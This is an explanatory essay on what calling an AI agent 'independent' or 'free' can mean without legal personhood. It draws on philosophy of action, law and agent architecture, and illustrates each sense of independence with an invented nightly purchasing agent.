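# What independence and freedom of action mean for artificial agents without legal personhood

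## Artificial agents and the lack of legal personhood

An artificial agent is a software system that takes in information, chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out. Companies already use such agents to answer customers, process documents and write code, and some agents can also make payments or send messages on someone's behalf. Their developers and sellers describe them as autonomous or independent, and sometimes as free to act. Yet no legal system treats an artificial agent as a person, and philosophers dispute whether one could have any moral standing. It is therefore not obvious what people can truthfully mean when they call an artificial agent "independent" or "free".

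The word "agent" has no settled meaning in computing. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and presents two current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools and keeps control over how it accomplishes the task. OpenAI's definition combines independence with acting on someone's behalf but does not specify what the agent is independent of. Anthropic's covers control over the method but not who sets the task. Neither definition settles whether software acts in the full sense or only behaves as if it did, which is a separate philosophical dispute.

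### From language model to agent

Developers build most of today's agents around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to input. On its own, the model returns an answer and stops, so it can describe how to book a flight but cannot book one.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, call the two missing parts the harness and the scaffold. The harness is a program that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold is further software that gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services. In each turn of the loop, the model's output sets out how to make progress on the task, the harness turns that output into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent,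 however capable its model is.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. On the first pass, the model might output a request to search for hotels. The harness runs the search and adds the results to a running record. On the next pass, the model receives the original request, the budget and the list of hotels, and outputs a request to book a room. If the booking fails because the room has gone, the harness adds the failure message to the record, and the model can try a different hotel on the next pass without anyone having written a rule for that case.

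Tools are the functions that the model can call in this way, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Some only retrieve information, while others act on the world and so matter far more for what an agent can bring about. For example, an agent without a payment tool can write a correct order but cannot place it.

An agent also has instructions and permissions, which are easy to confuse. Instructions are text that the model receives along with the task, such as a sentence telling it to stay under a certain budget. Permissions are limits that the harness or an outside service enforces. An instruction works only as far as the model's output conforms to it, whereas a spending cap on a payment card holds whatever the model outputs. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person agrees to the next step. Reid and colleagues describe these checkpoints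 as governing the agent's autonomy, meaning the degree to which it can decide on and execute actions independently. Autonomy in this sense therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. An engineer can use the same model to build one agent that runs all night and another that waits for a person's approval before every step.

Words such as "plan" and "decide" need some care when applied to artificial agents. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if they came from a human. They do not claim that the system has human-like understanding, intent or moral agency. This convention is sensible because it lets us describe what these systems do without prejudging what they are.

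### The parties around an agent

Several people and organisations usually stand behind a single agent. The developer trains the language model. As the Law Commission notes, only a few organisations develop the largest models. They make these models available to others, who train them further or build them into their own systems. The operator puts the agent to work, writing its standing instructions, connecting its tools and setting its permissions. The user is the person who gives the agent requests while it is running. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

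One party can fill several of these roles. Someone who runs a travel-booking agent for a family holiday is its operator, user and principal. When an airline runs a customer-service agent, the airline is the operator and principal, and a passenger typing a complaint is only a user, because the agent does not act on the passenger's behalf. The parties also differ in what they can do to the agent. A developer can retrain or withdraw the model, and an operator can remove a tool or shut the system down, but a user can mostly only make requests.

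In law, an agent is ordinarily someone who represents another, the principal, and can bind them, for instance by signing a contract. The legal philosopher Kurki (2019) finds the term "agent" ambiguous and avoids using it for representatives in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*. An artificial agent can work on a firm's behalf in the everyday sense without being its legal representative.

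### Legal personhood, moral personhood and consciousness

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Legal theorists disagree about how many rights and duties an entity must be able to hold to count as a legal person. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor distinguish a singularist view, on which the capacity to hold one right or duty is enough, from a cluster view, on which personhood consists of a large bundle of legal roles.

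Kurki holds a version of the cluster view and gives a good reason for preferring it. A single right is not enough to make its holder a legal person. If a legislature, worried that household robots feel pain, banned cruelty to them, the robots would gain a right, provided that robots can hold rights at all. But animals have similar protections today, and enslaved people had them in the past, and these protections did not make either group legal persons or stop people from buying and selling them.

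A company illustrates the bundle of rights, duties and powers that comes with legal personhood. Suppose a company with a dozen shareholders rents a warehouse. Its directors sign the lease, but the company owes the rent, and an unpaid landlord can sue the company but cannot ordinarily collect from the shareholders. If the roof leaks, the company can sue the landlord in its own name. The lease stays in force when directors retire or shareholders sell their shares. The company's claim to a sound roof is a right, its obligation to pay rent is a duty, and its ability to create both by signing is a legal power, meaning a capacity to change who owes what to whom. Legal personhood also has a practical side, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls being addressable. A company has a registration, a headquarters and designated people to receive claims, so anyone with a grievance knows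 where to take it.

Legal persons hold different bundles of rights and duties. As Novelli and colleagues point out, a company can make contracts and sue but cannot be a spouse, and EU data protection law gives it no data protection rights. Legal persons can also depend a good deal on others. A child is a legal person from birth but normally needs a guardian to make contracts or start a lawsuit, and a company can act only through its directors and employees.

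Most legal systems recognise two kinds of person, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026): natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish the two by the source of their status. The law creates a company and can end its existence, but it only recognises a human being, who exists whether or not anyone registers the birth. They also note that French-speaking lawyers call a company a *personne morale*, or "moral person", though the term has nothing to do with morality in the ordinary sense.

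In philosophy, a moral person is a being that others owe respect for its own sake or can hold morally responsible. Something can have legal personhood without moral personhood, or the reverse. A company is a legal person, but few people think its shareholders wrong it by winding it up. Roman law excluded enslaved people from most legal roles and treated them as things that could be sold, yet they were owed the same respect as anyone else. We therefore cannot infer how others ought to treat something from its lack of legal personhood alone.

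Consciousness is a separate matter. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, a paper opposing personhood for AI, use the word to mean that there is something it is like to be a system, as there is something it is like to be in pain. A company is a legal person even though it has no experiences of its own. Kurki argues that an AI system would not need felt experience to make legal contracts either, as long as its business partners could rely on it to act in line with what it had signed.

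Consciousness bears on the case for treating an AI system as a natural person. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) name sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the criteria that legal and philosophical writers usually cite, and they judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria. Hoel and Aguirre also think current systems are unlikely to be conscious. Because the two pairs disagree sharply about rights for AI, their agreement on this point carries some weight. It concerns present systems, though, and neither pair rules out that later ones might differ.

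AI systems do not have legal personhood. Alexander and colleagues find that every jurisdiction whose law addresses the question treats them as objects, not as subjects with rights and duties. Argentina's government has proposed a bill for companies run by AI, but it would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*).

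### Same status, different latitude

Kurki describes investment banks that use AI traders to buy and sell shares. The trading is faster than any human could follow, and most trades happen without human intervention. The software is still not a legal person. It has no more legal standing than a spell-checker that only underlines words until someone clicks. Every trade is made in the bank's name and with the bank's money, and it binds the bank.

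If two pieces of software have the same legal status but differ this much in how far they run by themselves and in what they can bring about, then "independent" and "free" must describe something other than legal status. The child and the company also support this conclusion, since both are legal persons and neither can do much in law without somebody else. Lacking legal personhood may well close off particular options, such as keeping money of one's own, but nobody can infer an agent's independence or freedom from its legal status alone.

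An invented case makes it easier to test what the words describe. A firm uses an artificial agent to buy its supplies. The agent works every night. It may order from any of four suppliers or place no order, and it may spend up to $500 an order without anyone's approval. It can send email. The firm can give it new instructions or stop it at any time.

The firm is both operator and principal, and an employee who types in a request is a user. Another company developed the language model. The orders are the firm's, just as the trades were the bank's, and an unpaid supplier has a claim against the firm, not the software. A second agent could have the same model, suppliers and limit, but a harness that holds each order until a manager approves it in the morning. The two agents would be alike in law, but most people would still call the first one more independent, with some justification.

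A firm's artificial purchasing agent, for example, might choose each night among four suppliers, or order nothing, without anyone telling it which to use. It may pick the cheapest, but it doesn't have to. That is more choice than many junior clerks have, and the agent can also write to people who aren't on any supplier list. But it can't place an order over $500. The firm gave it the job and the money, and another party supplied the model. Even if the firm leaves the agent alone for a year, it can stop it at any time. It is therefore unclear whether the agent is independent, and if so, of whom and in what respect. It is also unclear whether the agent is free or merely has options until someone decides otherwise.

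## Whether software acts or only behaves

Only something that acts can have freedom of action. A clerk acts when placing an order, but a river does not act even when it "flows freely", as people say, and a dam takes no freedom away from it. Before we can ask whether the purchasing agent is free to choose among its four suppliers, we need to know whether its nightly order is something it does or only something that happens in a computer.

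Watching what software does may not settle whether it acts or only behaves. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares someone who dives off a cliff into the sea with someone who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance move the two bodies in the same way for almost the whole descent, yet only the dive is an action. Engineers already call their systems agents, but this doesn't help either, because AI researchers often use the word without presupposing subjectivity or much moral responsibility, as Facal (2026) points out in the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

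### Acting for reasons

Most philosophers of action start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory. It explains action by intention, and intention by how the agent's mental states cause what it does.

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who shaped much of this tradition, added that an event is intentional only under a description. Suppose a clerk orders printer paper and unknowingly buys the last box in the supplier's warehouse. The clerk intentionally ordered paper but did not intentionally empty the warehouse, though both descriptions refer to the same event. The event still counts as the clerk's action because it is intentional under at least one description, whereas a sneeze is not intentional under any description.

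The order is intentional because the clerk has a reason for it. Anscombe's test was whether one can ask "Why did you do that?" and expect a reason in reply. For Davidson, the reason is also a cause. The clerk wants the office to have paper and believes that this order will provide it, and the desire and belief together cause the order. They have to cause it in the right way. In Davidson's best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the man to fall, but he does not drop him intentionally.

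Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that, for Davidson, a being can have beliefs and desires only if it has a language and the concepts of truth and falsity. It need not weigh its reasons before every act, as long as it could justify the act by them. On this view only human beings are agents. This excludes thermostats, but it also excludes cats and dogs, which many philosophers take as a sign that the standard is too strict. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency.

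The requirement that an agent have language once excluded every machine. It no longer clearly does, since the purchasing agent can output a sentence stating that it chose a supplier because the price was lowest. But as the climber's case shows, a sentence with the form of a reason explains the order only if the low price led to it, and a language model can produce a plausible justification for a choice that some other feature of its input caused. Even if the price did lead to the choice, a follower of Davidson will ask whether the model believes anything about prices or only produces text about them. Under the standard theory, this question matters, but there is no agreed way to answer it for software.

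### Prediction and observation

Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that avoids the question. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as if it were a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its information and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. If this works well enough, the system is an agent in the only sense Dennett thought worth having. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List quotes Dennett's requirement that the system be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the stance. A volcano doesn't meet this requirement, because attributing desires to it doesn't improve our predictions.

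A chess program is an easy case. Hardly anyone could trace its calculations, but a decent player can predict that it will take an undefended queen by treating it as a player who wants to win. A thermostat is a harder case. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte 2017) describes one that registers 15°C and is set to 25°C. If it turns on the heating, we can make sense of that by saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. If it cooled the room to 10°C, we could not. Laukyte adds that talking this way does not commit us to real wants in the device. It also gains us little, since anyone who knows how the switch works can make the same prediction without it. Dennett put the thermostat at the bottom of a continuous scale and saw no sharp point at which real belief begins.

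Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also set mental states aside, but they define an agent by three properties instead of by successful prediction. An agent is interactive, meaning that it changes state in response to a stimulus. It is autonomous only in the sense that it can change state without a stimulus, which is much weaker than self-rule. It is also adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

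Whether something is interactive, autonomous or adaptable depends on what we choose to observe. Floridi and Sanders call this choice a level of abstraction. Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* uses wine as one example, which a taster describes by colour and acidity and a buyer by price and supplier. A rock watched for ten seconds from ten metres away is not interactive, but over a long period its surroundings erode it. A swinging pendulum looks autonomous if we ignore air resistance, and adaptable once we include it. Software that learns looks like an agent to a user who sees only how it interacts with its surroundings. Someone who reads the code finds that the software only follows rules, so at that level it is neither adaptable nor an agent.

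Observers disagree about the purchasing agent in the same way. A supplier sees an order arrive unprompted and, if it replies that the goods are out of stock, may see the agent drop the order and go elsewhere. To the supplier, the agent seems to have all three properties. An engineer sees a timer start the program and a fixed calculation turn each input into an output. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show how human moral agents and computers differ. Its central question is whether a designer could ever escape responsibility for software that changes its own programming.

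The engineer's view does not refute the supplier's, however. If someone could write out the rules by which a human brain changes state, people would not look adaptable at that level either. So either nobody is an agent, or we should not look for agency in a complete description of the mechanism.

### Having something at stake

Barandiaran and colleagues want an account of agency that does not depend on the observer. They say an agent must meet three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

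Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because we find it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell stops this regress because it produces its own boundary, the membrane.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This turns out to be hard to define. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still going somewhere. One might instead look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment, but these would barely separate the diver from the person who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues settle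 on something weaker, which they express in three equations. In simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, the change in each state depends on both, so agent and environment have symmetric roles. Their effects on each other also depend on background conditions, and p stands for some of these. The third equation breaks the symmetry because, for a certain time, the agent's own state changes those conditions. The diver's muscles move, the ground no longer holds the diver up, and gravity makes the diver fall. When a ledge crumbles under someone, the conditions change just as much, but the person's state does not cause the change.

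Normativity means that the system regulates what it does by its own norms, and so can succeed or fail by them. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person, but they are not actions because they are not aimed at anything. Conversely, staying warm is a norm of a kitten's own body, but when its mother warms it, she is the one acting.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, drives its own movement, and falls apart if it finds no food. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as an organisation that regulates its interactions with its environment in ways that help sustain it. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces the same idea from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

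Most software does not qualify as an agent under this definition. *Defining Agency* explicitly excludes systems that only optimise a function someone else has fixed. A chess program meets a standard that its programmers chose, and losing does it no harm. The purchasing agent's orders keep the firm supplied but do not help keep the agent running. Engineers also decide which model, tools and files make up the agent, so it does not define its own boundary.

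But the account does not require life. It allows for other organisations that sustain themselves, such as a network of habits. It needs this flexibility to explain why a hunger striker, who goes against the needs of the body, is still acting. It can do so if the striker's norms come from commitments that hold a life together. Having allowed this, the account cannot exclude a program just because it has no metabolism. The program would need an organisation that its own activity sustains, which the purchasing agent lacks.

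### Five cases

The table applies the four accounts to five systems. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves give the verdict on the bacterium, and Floridi and Sanders explicitly include organisations. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the tests, and some are open to dispute.

| System | Standard theory | Intentional stance | Floridi and Sanders | Barandiaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
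| Thermostat | No: it has no reasons | Barely: the stance adds little | No: it only reacts, by fixed rules | No: its maker chose its boundary and its user the setting |
| Chess program | No: it has no beliefs about chess | Yes, within the game | Only if it learns, and only at a level that leaves out the code | No: winning is the programmers' norm |
| Bacterium | No: it has no reasons | Yes, in a small way | Yes, for someone observing how it moves and adjusts | Yes |
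| Company | Disputed: Davidson's conditions exclude it | Yes | Yes | Arguably, if it sustains its own organisation |
| Purchasing agent | Disputed: it outputs reasons but may not have any | Yes | Yes for a supplier, no for an engineer reading the code | No: the firm set its task and limits |

A thermostat and a bacterium both register a condition and respond in a way that tends to correct it. But a bacterium dies if its response fails, while a thermostat's failure only leaves a house cold. Because of that difference, Barandiaran and colleagues count only the bacterium as an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, count both. They define an agent as something that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because it runs once and stops,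 and its output does not normally affect its later input. A thermostat does qualify, because an "agenda" in their sense can come from a designer. The two accounts agree on how a thermostat works but disagree about whether an agent's standard must be its own or can be set by someone else.

List argues that "the company wants to expand" is more than shorthand for what its directors want. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single agent with goals, and they cannot explain it nearly as well otherwise. If we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. The argument does not extend to every group. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

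Tomczyk reaches a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that groups cannot meet Davidson's conditions but that some can meet those of Barandiaran and colleagues because their members are alive, even though the group itself is not. This dependence on members limits how far the comparison supports treating software as an agent, since a company consists of people who have reasons and a language model does not. Someone who accepts companies as agents because of the minds inside them can consistently reject the purchasing agent, but this is harder for someone who, like List, accepts companies because explaining them as agents works. List points out that software can need even less human participation than a company, which cannot act unless some of its members do.

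### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

If a system is an agent because treating it as one helps us predict it, then agency seems to depend on who is making the prediction. A being that could calculate the path of every atom in a stockbroker's body would not need to consider the stockbroker's beliefs and desires. It would be absurd to conclude that the stockbroker is an agent for us but not for that being.

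Dennett answered that the pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. The calculating being would predict every movement correctly but miss that the stockbroker could have placed the same order by telephone, by letter or in person, and that all of these would have been the same purchase.

List holds that successful prediction is evidence of agency but does not make a system an agent. On his account, a system is an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act on the two together, even if nobody has ever tried to predict its behavior.

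Realism seems to be the better answer, partly because it gives us something to check. If a program replays last year's purchase orders night by night, someone who treats it as a careful buyer will predict it well as long as prices and stocks stay as they were. When the usual supplier doubles its price, the program will still order from that supplier, because nothing in the program represents the price. The purchasing agent receives the new price as input and can switch. So before we decide that a system has the states List describes, we need to see how it behaves when circumstances change and, ideally, what happens inside it. A drawback of realism is that a critic can now ask whether a language model's internal states represent prices or only correlate with them, which is close to the question Dennett hoped to avoid.

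The objection is more serious for Floridi and Sanders, because they say that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. On their account, the purchasing agent stops being an agent when we look at the code, whereas a person's height stays the same whether we measure it in feet or metres. Their method is useful because it requires people who disagree to say what each of them is observing, but it doesn't settle which observations should count when we ask whether the agent is free.

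### Degrees of agency

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a profile rather than a yes-or-no property. The profile describes how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, and how well it can directly affect its surroundings, plan for the long term and act for reasons. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, explain that "autonomy" in this profile means functioning without outside intervention.

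On these dimensions, a chess program plans far ahead but affects nothing beyond the board, while a bacterium affects its surroundings directly but hardly plans at all. The purchasing agent is strongly goal-directed, spends real money, and runs without intervention until an order would exceed $500. It can also plan a sequence of steps, at least within one night's work. Whether it acts for reasons remains uncertain, but the profile allows other questions about the agent to be answered without resolving that dispute.

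Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think we lose something important if we speak only of degrees of agency. We trust agents but only rely on machines, and we should keep fail-safes in place for a system that only resembles an agent. They therefore want a threshold, which is that something must be up to the system. A cat can decide whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair. A Mars rover can't decide whether to explore. What an agent does must also depend on its abilities, its environment and its own history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual.

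They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents in this sense, but that a model with a suitable architecture and tools might become one. Memory and tools have since become ordinary parts of an agent's scaffold, so that conclusion may not apply to the purchasing agent, which keeps a record as it works and whose earlier results affect its later steps. But an engineer could give a copy of the same model the same record, and the copy would then have the same history, which cannot happen with a cat. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, are more sceptical and deny that current AI has even the basic agency of a bacterium.

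The opposing case rests on what these systems must work out for themselves. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, treats AI agency as real and as a source of both usefulness and risk. Solving a problem requires understanding the goal and identifying the plans and smaller goals that lead to it, which a user often cannot specify in advance. The firm can ask for supplies without specifying whom to email first or what to do if a supplier does not reply. The agent's outputs determine both. This is a good reason to say that some of the means are up to the agent, even if the end is not. In that respect, the agent differs from a rover that follows a prescribed route.

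### How much agency freedom requires

To speak of an agent's freedom of action, we have to be able to tell when something has prevented it from acting, which takes some agency, but not much. The $500 limit prevents the purchasing agent from placing a larger order because the agent has a goal, has information about its options, and would have ordered more if the payment system had allowed it. A dam does not prevent a river from doing anything in this sense, because the river has no goal. List's three conditions are enough for this kind of agency, provided that we read "belief" and "goal" as names for the roles that states play in producing behaviour, without assuming any experience behind them. The purchasing agent acts in that modest sense. The thermostat meets the same conditions only trivially, and since it can only switch the heating on or off, there is little to say about its freedom.

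Working without supervision requires no more agency than this, but some other claims do. If we want to blame the agent for a bad order, it matters whether it had reasons and could understand them, so the standard theory becomes relevant again. If we want to say that its goals are its own, we have to answer Barandiaran and colleagues' point about norms from outside. Someone can therefore accept that the agent has options, and that a spending limit removes some of them, while denying both stronger claims.

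Legal status plays no part in any of the four accounts, whose tests concern reasons, predictions, changes of state and self-maintenance. In *Defining Agency*, the word "legal" appears only in a remark about the contexts in which people talk about agency. List and Laukyte discuss legal rights for software, but they treat agency as part of the case for such rights, so the rights cannot be what confers it. A smuggling ring is not a legal person, yet it buys boats and changes its routes when the coastguard does. If a legislature made the purchasing agent a legal person, the same model would run in the same loop, and it would be no more or less an agent than before.

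## What it means to be independent

The purchasing agent acts, at least in a modest sense. It is harder to say whether it is also independent, because people use that word in several senses. An independent adult has left home and supports herself. An independent auditor is paid by clients but does not let them influence the audit. An independent country governs itself, even if it is heavily in debt to other countries. An independent contractor decides how to do a job that someone else wants done. Two tosses of a coin are independent because the first does not affect the second.

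Dictionaries list most of these uses separately. Merriam-Webster's *independent* has separate senses for not being under others' control, not looking to others for opinions or guidance, and not relying on others for care or livelihood. The auditor is independent in the second sense but not the third, since she relies on clients for her livelihood but not for her opinions. The word cannot mean needing nothing from anyone, because then it would be true of nobody. The entry for *independent* in Noah Webster's 1828 Dictionary describes God as the only perfectly independent being and adds that no one is independent "for the supply of their wants".

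### Six senses of the word

Two things are causally separate in some respect if neither affects the other in that respect and no common cause affects both. A baker in Lisbon and a nurse in Osaka who have never heard of each other choose their lunches in this way. Statisticians have a related notion. They call two events independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

as with two dice, which both show a six one time in thirty-six. Causal separateness is the usual reason for expecting this equation to hold.

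This matters for software when one program checks another. Suppose two agents read every invoice and each misreads one in twenty. If their errors are independent, they will both misread only one invoice in 400. But if both run on the same language model, an odd layout that misleads one may mislead the other, and in the worst case they will both misread one in twenty. Programs that different teams wrote with different methods are a better check. Such programs can be causally separate from each other and still be under the same manager's control.

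A useful agent has to respond to its surroundings, so it can't be causally separate from them. The cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, describes a weaker independence, in which a stimulus affects what the agent does only through the agent's goals. When an email advertises cheap paper, for example, the purchasing agent might order some only if the firm needs it that night.

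Unsupervised operation means carrying out a task without a person directing or approving the steps. The usual human example is the independent contractor. According to the US Internal Revenue Service (2017), a worker is generally an independent contractor if the payer has the right to control only the result of the work, not what the worker does or how. For example, a homeowner can require that a roof not leak but cannot tell the roofer which ladder to use. An employee whose manager never checks their work is as unsupervised as the roofer, but is still an employee because the manager has the right to control how the work is done, even without using it.

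Writers on AI agents often use "autonomy" to mean operating without supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user. A program can be independent in this sense without deciding anything. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of trading algorithms that rigidly execute strategies their firms wrote in advance. These algorithms are not autonomous by that paper's definition, which allows an agent outside input but requires its decisions to come mainly from the agent itself.

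Self-sufficiency is the ability to reach a goal without resources or help from others. A hermit who grows all his own food comes close to it, and so does a chess program on a laptop with no internet connection, though it still needs electricity. Other people still have power over both, because a landlord can evict the hermit and the laptop's owner can delete the program.

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, give a formal definition of the opposite relation. In simplified notation, agent i depends on agent j for a task τ, in context c and at time t, when

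LoPow(i, τ, c, t) and Pow(j, τ, c, t)

LoPow means that i lacks the power to do the task, and Pow means that j has it. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this dependence objective because it holds whether or not either party knows about it. By this definition, the purchasing agent depends on its suppliers, because it cannot make or deliver paper and they can. Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish needing any one of several others from needing all of them. The purchasing agent needs only one of its four suppliers, but it always needs both the language model and the firm's money. Their definition is too broad in one respect, because it also covers cases where i could use its own resources but would find j's more convenient, as when someone who owns a bicycle takes the bus.

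Self-sufficiency is a poor measure of how much control people have over their lives. Ratzka (2003), in *What is Independent Living*, explains that disabled people who demand independent living want choice and control in everyday life, not to do everything by themselves. Someone who needs an assistant to get dressed can still decide when to get up and what to wear.

Independence of judgement means basing a conclusion on the evidence, whatever others would like it to be. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), explains that auditors need a state of mind free from influence and must also look independent to a reasonable and informed outsider. It lists self-interest, familiarity and intimidation among the threats to independence. An auditor can resist all of these without being self-sufficient, since the audit still depends on the client's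 records.

The nearest equivalent for software is an agent's control over its own beliefs, which Castelfranchi (1995) describes in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*. The agent checks whether new information is relevant and credible before accepting it, and nobody can change its beliefs with promises or threats. Similarly, a supplier can pay someone to say that its paper is the cheapest, but not to believe it. If a supplier emails the purchasing agent that its price is the lowest, but the listed prices show otherwise, an agent with independent judgement will go by the listed prices. An agent that accepts the email lacks that judgement even though it works unsupervised, and the lack of supervision makes the mistake worse because nobody is there to catch it.

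An agent has goal independence if it pursues goals of its own rather than goals adopted from someone else. Castelfranchi calls this motivational autonomy and contrasts it with executive autonomy, which covers only how an agent carries out a goal. A teenager who is determined to become a vet against her parents' wishes has a goal of her own, even if she lives entirely on their money. A possible software example is a computer game character whose "hunger" value rises until it produces the goal of finding food. Nobody sends the character that goal, but a designer built in the hunger, so it is debatable whether the goal is the character's own.

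Independence from another's power means that nobody can intervene at will, whether or not anyone does. Countries are independent in this sense. In 1931, Germany and Austria planned a customs union, although a treaty barred Austria from giving up its independence without the consent of the League of Nations' council. When the dispute reached the international court in The Hague, *Opinion individuelle de M. Anzilotti*, a separate opinion by one of the judges, defined an independent state as one that is not subject to the authority of any other state. In Anzilotti's view, Austria remained independent despite its practical dependence on other countries and the serious economic and military restrictions imposed by the peace treaty, because these did not put it under another state's legal authority. A country can therefore be independent without being self-sufficient or especially free.

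Most software is in somebody's power, because somebody can shut it down. The exceptions would be programs that nobody can reach any more.

### Independent of whom, and in what?

All six senses describe relations, so "the agent is independent" is incomplete, like "the agent is taller". In Castelfranchi's full schema, X is independent of Y, for a goal or action Z, in a context C. He calls this relation "autonomous", and Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) use "dependent" for its opposite in *Founding Autonomy*. A sixteen-year-old may be independent of her parents in choosing her weekend clothes but not in choosing where she lives. The answer about clothes changes on Monday if she has to wear a school uniform.

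A claim of independence has to specify the sense of "independent" as well as fill in the schema's three blanks. For example, the claim that the purchasing agent is independent of the firm as to the choice of supplier at night is true if it means that nobody at the firm directs the choice, but false if it means that nobody at the firm could direct it.

| Sense | Independent of (Y) | As to (Z) | In context (C) | Answer for the purchasing agent |
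|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal separateness | The suppliers' prices | Which supplier it picks | Any night | No: it receives the prices as input |
| Unsupervised operation | The firm's staff | Orders up to $500 | At night, unless someone steps in | Yes |
| Self-sufficiency | The firm, the model's developer and the suppliers | Getting supplies | Any night | No: it needs money, a model and goods |
| Independence of judgement | The suppliers | Comparing offers | When an email contradicts the listed prices | Unknown until someone tests it |
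| Goal independence | The firm | Keeping the firm supplied | As long as it has this job | No: the firm set the goal |
| Independence from another's power | The firm | Whether it keeps running | At any time | No: the firm can stop it |
| Independence from another's power | A supplier | Whether it keeps running | At any time | Yes: a supplier can refuse an order but cannot stop the agent |

A company that sells such agents can truthfully advertise this one as independent because it works without supervision, and a critic can truthfully deny that it is independent because the firm can stop it at any time. The two claims are compatible because they use "independent" in different senses.

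Combining the answers into a single score would not help. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous, dependent on the setting, and made up of several dimensions, including self-sufficiency. An agent with a higher spending limit than the purchasing agent but only one supplier would need less approval, but a supplier could halt it more easily, so neither agent is obviously more independent overall.

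Gaining independence in one respect can mean losing it in another. As Castelfranchi and Falcone point out, belonging to an organisation restricts an agent but can also give it powers and resources that increase its autonomy. The firm limits what the purchasing agent can spend, but it also provides the money. If the firm cut it off completely, the agent would be free of the firm's instructions but unable to buy anything.

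### Strong and weak autonomy

Some philosophers would say that none of these relations amounts to real autonomy, which an agent either has or lacks. Luck and d'Inverno call this the strong view in *Autonomy*. On this view, an autonomous agent has free will and can exercise it. It generates its own goals, chooses between them, and adopts other agents' goals only to further its own ends. Much practical work on software agents instead takes what they call the weak view, which treats autonomy as independence that is relative and comes in degrees.

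Luck and d'Inverno consider the weak view useful but distinguish autonomy from independence. An agent does not lose its autonomy just because it depends on another agent for a particular goal. A surgeon cannot operate without an anaesthetist, for example, but still decides whether to operate. They also note that an agent may lack autonomy because its behaviour is fixed, rather than because it depends on anyone. A wind-up clock runs without help until its spring runs down, but it is not autonomous. Independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy in the strong sense. Luck and d'Inverno keep it as a practical approximation because it lets us compare agents by degree. This is reasonable as long as we don't take a high degree of independence as evidence of free will.

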